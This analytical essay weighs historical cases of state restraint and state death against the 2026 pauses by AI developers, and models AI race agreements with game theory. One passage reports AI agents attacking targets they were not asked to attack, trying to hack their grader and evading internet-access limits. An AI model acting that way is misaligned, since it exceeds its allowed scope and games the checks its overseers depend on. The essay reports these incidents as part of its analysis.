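People often support the selection argument with stories of peaceful nations that aggressive neighbours destroyed. These stories are weak evidence because people remember them for their dramatic endings. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who refused to fight invaders in 1835 and lost nearly everything, are a standard warning against pacifism. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has not been conquered since, is a less memorable example.

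Suppose that 40 of the world's 200 states hold back and 10% of them fall, while 20% of the other 160 fall. A historian who studies only the 36 fallen states will find four that held back and could use each one to write a convincing warning against restraint, even though states that held back were half as likely to fall as the others.

Restraint is also hard to distinguish from weakness, since a country with a small army may be unable to afford a larger one. Since states that expect an attack usually arm, the best-armed states may also have the most dangerous neighbours. Hardly any of the states in these cases held back because they were unsure what the far future should look like. Their histories are evidence about what happens to states that stay unarmed, give up a weapon or stand alone, whatever their reasons.

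### How often do states die?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted deaths among all states, including obscure ones. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. *How States Die* (Kinstler, 2026) reports Fazal's count that 66 of 207 states had died by 2000. Older states did worse, and nearly half of those on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's book *State Death*.

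Fazal says there were about a third as many states in that period as there are now, so perhaps 65. If one of those 65 states died every three years, each faced a risk of about 0.5% a year, or 5% over a decade and 40% over a century. By this rough calculation, a country that planned to deliberate for a century under nineteenth-century conditions would have been in serious danger even if holding back made no difference to its risk.

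Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. She attributes this to a commitment problem, in which each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in this way between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Diplomatic recognition also affected the risk. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal says the absence of missions was often a prelude to invasion.

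The same study found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. This counts against the selection argument, according to which actors that lose relative power eventually lose everything else. But many weak states survived because no nearby state wanted to destroy them, and that would not help a state whose neighbour did.

Conquest was also less permanent than proponents of the argument assume. About half of the states that lost their independence by force later regained it, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their recovery.

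Counts of this kind leave out peoples that other governments never recognised as states. Gleditsch says that a book by Lemke covers groups that, since 1810, have controlled territory without recognition. Counting only recognised states probably makes the outcomes look better than they were, because many indigenous peoples lost their land in the same period.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more careful, and that trade gave them cheaper ways to obtain other countries' resources. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) disputes how much the norm explains,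 because seizures of small pieces of territory have not declined.

By 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Fazal was arguing in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm against conquest was crumbling. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, examines several ways this erosion could spread, such as the growing power of states that want to change their borders. But about four in five pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. A weak state can therefore be safe for a long time if strong states are satisfied with their territory and willing to defend the norm. However, the norm does not stop a rival from outgrowing every other state without crossing a border.

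### Restraint that ended in ruin

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands lived under Nunuku's Law, a covenant of peace. *Moriori* (Davis and Solomon, 2009) traces it to a chief who stopped a battle, forbade murder and cannibalism, and cursed anyone who disobeyed. The islands are 767 km from mainland New Zealand, and that distance protected the Moriori until two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, got the use of a European ship.

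The ship brought about 900 people in two trips. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, most of the first 470 were sick when they landed, and the rest arrived 18 days later. About a thousand Moriori met to decide what to do. Some of the younger ones argued for fighting, since they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that the law was a moral imperative, and the council decided against killing anyone. The newcomers thought the Moriori were meeting to prepare for war. They killed between a fifth and a sixth of the Moriori and enslaved the others.

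The Moriori survived as a people, but in 1870 a colonial land court awarded nearly all of the Chatham Islands to their invaders. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that the Moriori signed a settlement of their historical claims with the Crown in 2020, 185 years after the invasion.

This case shows how fast an unarmed people can lose nearly everything. But the Moriori were certain that killing was wrong and accepted the consequences, so they are an example of refusing certain means, not of deferring a decision about values. An actor that armed itself while deliberating would have been in a very different position, especially during those 18 days.

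The largest example of ruin comes from ancient China, where the kingdom of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC and founded an empire. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), describes how Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up land without fighting, until each was the size of a single prefecture. Qi, once the strongest state, withdrew into isolation after an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Isolation may have helped Qi outlast the others, but it had no potential allies left when Qin attacked.

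Most of Qin's victims were not restrained, however. The six states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars involving great powers between 356 and 221 BC. Zhao built a formidable cavalry and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour while Qin was growing. These states mainly failed to cooperate, and more ambition would not have fixed that.

### Restraint that a rival exploited

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments didn't learn its full scale until a leading scientist defected in 1989.

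The Soviet government seems to have gained very little from cheating for so long. The United States still had nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack as well as a nuclear one. The best-known victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens, at least 60 of whom died when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. An actor can evidently give up a weapon safely if it keeps another that serves the same purpose. The case is much weaker evidence about giving up the most powerful weapon available. It also shows how much a cheating state can hide when a treaty has no inspections. The United States voiced suspicions after the Sverdlovsk outbreak and in 1984 formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but it could not find out how large the programme was.

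When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia by 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

It isn't clear that Ukraine could have kept the nuclear weapons, though many people conclude that it should have. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed money and time to make the warheads usable when it was poor and needed foreign help. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine finished. Western governments held back too, and Fazal thinks their relatively weak response to the annexation of Crimea probably encouraged Putin.

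Ukraine's government survived the invasion because Ukrainians fought much harder than Putin expected and other countries sent weapons and money. The state showed restraint and escaped ruin, but Russian forces wrecked whole cities and killed a great many people.

Critics of restraint most often cite Britain between the world wars. From 1919 to 1932, British governments planned their military spending on the assumption that no major war would occur for ten years. In 1922, the Washington naval treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and by then Germany was openly rearming.

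The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may not have helped Japan. The American economy was several times as large as Japan's, so an unlimited race in the 1920s would probably have left Japan with much less than the three-fifths of the American fleet that the treaty allowed. But one clause did hurt the United States and Britain by barring them from strengthening most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan captured several of those bases within months of entering World War II.

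Britain's more serious mistake was to respond slowly once the danger was visible. Hitler came to power in January 1933 and Britain went to war in September 1939, so it had 80 months to prepare. If rearming took five years, a government that hesitated for a year and a half would just be ready in time, and one that hesitated for three years would be 16 months late. British military spending did not rise steeply until the second half of the 1930s. Earlier restraint made the delay worse, because shipyards and arms factories had closed for lack of orders and skilled workers had left.

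Even so, Britain survived. The radar stations and fighters it bought in the last years of peace were ready in 1940, and the German army could not easily cross the Channel. France had kept a larger army and built strong fortifications, but it fell in six weeks.

### Restraint that held

Japanese armies used muskets on a huge scale in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. According to the popular account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, then gave up firearms and went back to the sword, and the country stayed safe for two and a half centuries.

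Historians have shown that Japan's shoguns restricted who could make guns but did not abolish them. The regional lords kept muskets in their armouries, and villagers also owned large numbers of guns, which they used to protect their crops from wild animals. Demand for guns fell largely because the wars had ended.

The corrected story is less encouraging for cautious actors. Japan's limits on guns came after one family had defeated all its rivals, and they held because that family could punish any lord who broke them, so they provide little evidence about restraint between equals. Japan was safe from foreign conquest because it was an island country and no strong power was trying hard to conquer it. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan could not keep them out, and it soon had to sign treaties that took away control of its tariffs.

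But Japan then caught up, defeating China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, about fifty years after the American ships came. An actor can fall two centuries behind in weapons and still recover, as long as nobody takes everything in the meantime.

Neutral countries that armed heavily have a mixed record. In the Second World War, Switzerland mobilised about a tenth of its population and prepared to blow up the Alpine tunnels that Germany and Italy relied on for trade. In 1940, German officers drew up a plan to invade Switzerland, but Hitler never used it. Sweden, which built up its forces as the war went on, also stayed out of it.

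Both countries also made concessions. Swiss banks bought German gold, and Sweden sold Germany iron ore and let German soldiers cross its territory by train until 1943. An invader would have suffered heavy losses for things it could mostly get by asking. Neither country's independence would have been secure if Germany had won the war.

Belgium was neutral and armed in 1914, with modern forts at Liège and a promise from the great powers, including Prussia, to respect its neutrality. Germany invaded anyway because its plan for defeating France ran through Belgium. Fazal's finding about buffer states seems to explain the invasion better than Belgium's own policy does. The Netherlands stayed neutral in both world wars. Germany left it alone in the first but overran it in five days in the second, when Dutch territory had become useful to its plan.

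Belgium did get something for its treaty. The invasion helped to bring Britain into the war, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918.

### Why coalitions stopped Napoleon but not Qin

Expansionists have often lost too. Napoleon lost his empire, and Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost all their conquests within a few years. In ancient China, Wu captured the capital of its great rival Chu in 506 BC, and another neighbour conquered Wu 33 years later. Hui describes five Chinese states that tried and failed to dominate the others before Qin succeeded.

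The usual explanation for how weaker states survive is balancing. States that fear a rising power combine against it or build up their own strength. Some theorists treat balancing as close to a law of international politics. Conquest is also supposed to become harder as it spreads, because armies weaken far from home and conquered people resist. Hui accepts that both protect the weak, but argues that a determined state can overcome them. Ancient China had a working balance of power for about three centuries before Qin destroyed it.

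From 356 BC, Qin reformed itself more thoroughly than its rivals had. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, taxed nearly everything above subsistence and conscripted all its men. Before the reforms, Qin had started 7% of the wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 such wars, 54% of the total, and won 47 of them.

Other states formed an alliance against Qin in only eight cases. Opposing a strong state is expensive, and each state would rather another did the fighting. Qi also looked stronger than Qin until 288 BC, so Qin was not the obvious enemy. And Qin was very good at breaking alliances. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi, but handed over only six after Chu agreed. In 247 BC an alliance under a capable general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread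 a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again.

Qin also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its enemies could not recover. By 257 BC it held about half of the territory in the system, and the other six states combined could no longer match it on paper.

A coalition may have to confront an expansionist state before most of its members have been attacked. Suppose one state has 30% of all power and six others share the rest equally, with just under 12% each. If the first state absorbs two of its neighbours, it will have 53%, so the remaining four must join the fight before the second conquest is complete.

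In Europe, the first states that tried to dominate the continent were much less efficient than Qin. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices to raise cash. They were constantly close to bankruptcy and could rarely hold what they conquered. The French Revolution changed this by introducing conscription and a better tax system, and Napoleon came close to doing what Qin had done.

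Hui gives several reasons why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded. Revolutionary France alarmed everybody at once, whereas Qin's reforms were improved versions of what its neighbours were already doing. Qin raised all 600,000 men it sent against Chu from its own population, but half of the 600,000 Napoleon took to Russia in 1812 came from allies who could change sides. Because Napoleon needed the states he defeated, he couldn't destroy their armies, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him. Britain was also rich enough to lure his allies away.

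Other scholars think Hui confuses cause and effect, and point out that Chinese kingdoms also adopted self-defeating policies early in the period. The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference mattered. Hui does address some alternative explanations, noting that China also had mountain ranges and great rivers, so geography alone is a weak explanation.

Hui doubts that Qin could have won without deceit and massacre. If that is right, Qin's lack of scruples was an advantage, and this part of the history supports the selection argument. Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only 15 years after it unified China, as its exhausted subjects rebelled. But the states it had destroyed did not permanently regain their independence. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire, using the administration that Qin had left behind.

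The successful coalitions are mixed evidence for restraint, because some of their members were expansionist themselves. Britain and Russia had built large empires before they fought Napoleon. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, helped to defeat Hitler, and kept all three until 1991. A coalition may well save a cautious state, but that state has little control over who joins or what they take in return.

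### What the survivors had

A state's location mattered at least as much as its weapons. The Alps, the Channel and the Pacific gave defenders time and made attacks harder, while Belgium lay on the best route to Paris. Weapons helped, but France had plenty in 1940 and still fell, and the Moriori's neighbours in New Zealand had muskets and often destroyed one another with them.

Allies mattered most for states that could not win alone, but they often arrived only in time to restore a country after its defeat. Restoration required a surviving people and a rival of the conqueror strong enough to carry it out. Belgium had both in 1918, but Qi had no possible rescuer when it fell in 221 BC.

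The amount of warning varied enormously.

| Who | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moriori, 1835 | 18 days between the two landings | Conquest and enslavement |
| Belgium, 1914 | Under two days between Germany's ultimatum and its invasion | Occupation of most of the country until 1918 |
| Britain, 1933–39 | 80 months between Hitler's appointment and war | Survival, with allies |
| Ukraine, 2014–22 | Eight years between the annexation of Crimea and the full-scale invasion | Survival as a state, with heavy losses |
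| Zhao, 284–262 BC | 22 years between Qin's emergence as the clear threat and its attack | Crushing defeat in 260 BC, conquest in 228 BC |

Zhao had the longest warning and wasted it. In 279 BC, it agreed to make peace with Qin, which wanted to invade Chu without worrying about its rear. After 262 BC, Zhao's armies held Qin off for two years, until Qin bribed officials to have the commander removed. Britain and Ukraine started late but used much of the time they had. A cautious actor therefore needs to decide in advance what it will treat as a warning and how it will respond. Otherwise, it may spend the whole period arguing about whether the danger is real.

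### What an AI transition might remove

AI most obviously threatens the warning period. Britain could see German factories and count German aircraft, and it still took years to respond. A country or company could improve an AI system inside existing data centres, which outsiders would find much harder to observe. The pace would also differ. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, Britain's 80 months would contain 17 doublings. But data centres, power stations and robot factories are hard to hide, so a rival that needed many more of them would still give some notice.

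Distance and terrain would protect people less from cyberattacks and persuasion, which are no harder to carry out across seas and mountains. Physical barriers such as the English Channel would still hinder an army of robots.

AI could also remove some of the limits on earlier conquerors. Napoleon depended on allied soldiers who could desert him. A state with enough loyal machines would not need allies, and would have less reason to spare the people it defeated. Conquered territory has usually been expensive to govern because it takes officials, police and some cooperation from the inhabitants. AI might supply the officials and police. Qin's conquests lasted partly because it turned defeated kingdoms into ordinary prefectures, and a conqueror with AI administrators might be able to do the same almost anywhere.

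This would also make recoveries like those in Fazal's data less likely. Half of the violently conquered states in that data came back, often because their people kept resisting and the occupier eventually weakened or left. A population whose strikes, desertions and ambushes have no effect has much less chance of outlasting its conqueror.

Coalitions could both have less time to form and find it harder to identify the rising power. In China, six states with a combined advantage could not agree for decades on which of their neighbours was the most dangerous. Governments watching several AI developers in several countries might find it just as hard to agree, and if growth became fast enough, the leader could pass half of the world's output before they did. Nuclear weapons are the main protection that none of the earlier victims had, and a state that can retaliate with them has less need of a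 coalition.

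## Do AI developers that hold back lose ground?

Some of the companies building the most capable AI models apply the selection argument to themselves. They say the technology could be catastrophic, but they defend building it partly on the grounds that others would lead if they stopped. A few of them have also held back at times, so the industry offers a partial test of whether cautious actors lose power. The test is partial because these companies hold back mainly out of fear of accidents and misuse, not uncertainty about what the far future should look like. Their rivals may be less careful, but they aren't obviously more confident in their values.

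### Why build something dangerous?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

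He also thinks a careful company can improve the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies because they prefer one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why, and the companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

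Anthropic gave investors a more commercial version of the argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A month later, Amodei called recursive self-improvement with no human involved "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Anthropic means to keep people involved, but a company that expects to lose without more automation will find it hard to decide where to stop automating.

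Some critics call this reasoning self-fulfilling. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing itself. Each company can truthfully say that its competitors would carry on without it, and they can say the same about that company. If one company stopped alone, it might achieve little, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

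Others call it self-serving. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained in Freedom Bunker that incumbents would write rules aimed at companies with large legal teams and that those rules would shut out newcomers, though he didn't discuss motives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company can profit from a true argument, so a better test is whether developers still hold back when doing so is expensive.

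### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the required safeguards were ready, the company would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until its safeguards caught up.

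Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, with provisions for outside reviewers. It separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. By April, Anthropic (2026) had marked two of the roadmap's goals as complete: launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

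Anthropic's new policy makes its restraint depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

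The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if the others keep going. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change adds that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

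A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times, when he asked, that the company would keep its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. If he is right, the harm from the change goes beyond losing one company's pause, because developers who might hold back if they trusted their rivals now have less reason to trust them.

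The condition also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when it would be most useful. Nobody has a significant lead in such a race, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to stop. Epoch AI found that developers held the lead in capabilities for a median of about seven weeks, and Anthropic decides whether a lead that short is significant.

### What they held back in 2026

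The new policy's first test came almost immediately. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay fits the policy, since Anthropic held back when it thought it was well ahead.

The late-summer pauses followed accidents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company was also slowing releases.

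OpenAI gives the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused in September because an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

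| Announced or reported | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
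| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first, longest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks |

None of these was a complete halt. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. By 1 December AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's September pause had ended at least in part.

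### Did restraint cost them anything?

If a developer takes the lead two weeks later than planned and its rivals keep to their schedules, a typical seven-week lead shrinks to five. A six-week delay leaves one week, and a four-month delay like the one for Mythos would be longer than two typical leads combined. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

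The same finding suggests that a lost lead is fairly easy to regain. If the lead changes about every seven weeks, most developers spend most of their time behind, yet they keep competing. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer that made no progress would fall half a point behind in two weeks and 1.6 points behind in six. Even after four months, the gap would be less than five points. A company that only delays a release may lose less, because it can often keep using the model in its own research.

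Anthropic's position in 2026 changed about as quickly as we would expect from these numbers. Mowshowitz thinks its models did poorly compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter, but that Opus 5.5 then became clearly the best available. Google has since released four Gemini 4 models, between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. Google may have gained at the expense of companies that paused, but it might have released the same models anyway.

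Anthropic's revenue doesn't clearly show that holding back hurt it either. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% on the second. Those figures imply that revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, when Anthropic was holding Mythos back, and that growth slowed after the release. Losing its lead may have hurt revenue after a delay, but Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular models, problems with data retention and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and mentions a possible seasonal dip.

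After its August pause, OpenAI had by 11 September stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company with more demand than it can serve can delay its next product without losing many sales. OpenAI nevertheless says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

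Investors didn't seem very worried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus and warned that safety measures might slow its progress and revenue growth. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each. They rose 7 or 8% on the morning Amodei published his second essay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait a few weeks.

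Restraint may even help a developer attract and keep staff. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution partly to resignations and to warnings from former researchers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September with a public warning about the danger of AI. The evidence is only a few cases and an employer's account of its own appeal, but it suggests that racing can drive away some of the people a developer needs.

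All this is weak evidence about how much ground a developer would lose in a long pause. The pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, so neither was holding back while the other continued at full speed. Companies may also choose to pause when they have little to lose, for instance when they are ahead or short of computing power. And a delay to pretraining in November can't affect sales until the resulting model would have been ready. No leading developer has yet stopped for a year while the others continued.

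Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gave up. Tech Trenches observes that only Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally supposed to start, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is safe to begin. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that during the delay the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

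A pause of a given length could soon set a developer back further. The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that help doubles the speed of progress for everyone, a six-week delay would set a developer back as far as a twelve-week delay did before.

### From acting alone to acting together

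Anthropic's position has shifted several times. Its 2023 policy promised a pause whatever its rivals did, but in the February version that promise depended on Anthropic's lead. According to Tech Trenches, the company made another pledge in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The writer called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

In September, Amodei set out a plan for slowing down together, which he linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees in the industry. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He believes researchers can learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

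His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also thinks it has only partly kept its promise on evaluators, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

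Its rivals replied warmly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff he was open to a pause coordinated with other developers. He now agreed with Amodei and promised to let evaluators in. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was supportive too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing research as fast as before. That would not slow the race, because companies would still use each model to help build the next.

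General agreement has not yet led to agreed terms. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman explained to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed. On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared standards so that companies would not suffer for being careful. It also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which goes further than a delay.

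Amodei's second essay came out the same day, and this time he announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Besides the pretraining delay, it would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

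Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a delay of 14 days per model generation absurdly short. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If it took six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, Anthropic's rule would delay that by at most 84 days, and the proposed law would delay it by up to a year or a year and a half.

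The steps still show that a developer will do a little without waiting for its rivals. But the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days may indicate how much more restraint Amodei thinks Anthropic could exercise without losing ground if everyone else had to follow the same rule.

### What the two governments want

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But later that month his administration agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord is voluntary. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

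Alberto reports that China dismissed the plan in Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has some grounds for that complaint, because it would be agreeing to slow down while remaining behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and that he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

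Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions by itself, and puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is safer than Amodei does. If American companies trained two frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, they would lose at most four to six months a year, so a lead of six to twelve months could last one to three years. It would probably last longer, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy.

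## Which agreements would make restraint safe?

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep a bargain that neither would keep if they met only once. Suppose two powers choose each year whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if one breaks the bargain and the other responds by racing from then on, the first gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year, compared with continued restraint.

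Whether a power gains by cheating depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more, so a government that values next year's payoff half as much as this year's would gain nothing by cheating.

### When one betrayal can win everything

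That result assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that a year of cheating gives the cheat permanent dominance with probability h, and that dominance is worth 5 a year forever. If the attempt fails, both sides race as before. In this illustration, restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5

| Chance that a year of cheating brings permanent dominance | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
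|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | None below 1 |

Once h exceeds one half, no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating, because a more patient government also cares more about dominating its rival forever. This is the central difficulty for agreements about AI. Unlike a country that cheats on a fishing quota for a year and gets some extra fish, a country that secretly trains a much better AI might never face retaliation.

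The limit of one half depends on the payoffs. If dominance were worth 21 a year instead of 5, the limit would be 10%. If the winner had a 50% chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, dominance would be worth 2.5 a year on average, less than restraint. A government with a δ of 0.8 would then keep the agreement even if cheating were certain to put it ahead.

Agreements should be easier between governments that both fear losing control of AI. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American effort to get there first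 might start a race between them.

### Holding back in small steps

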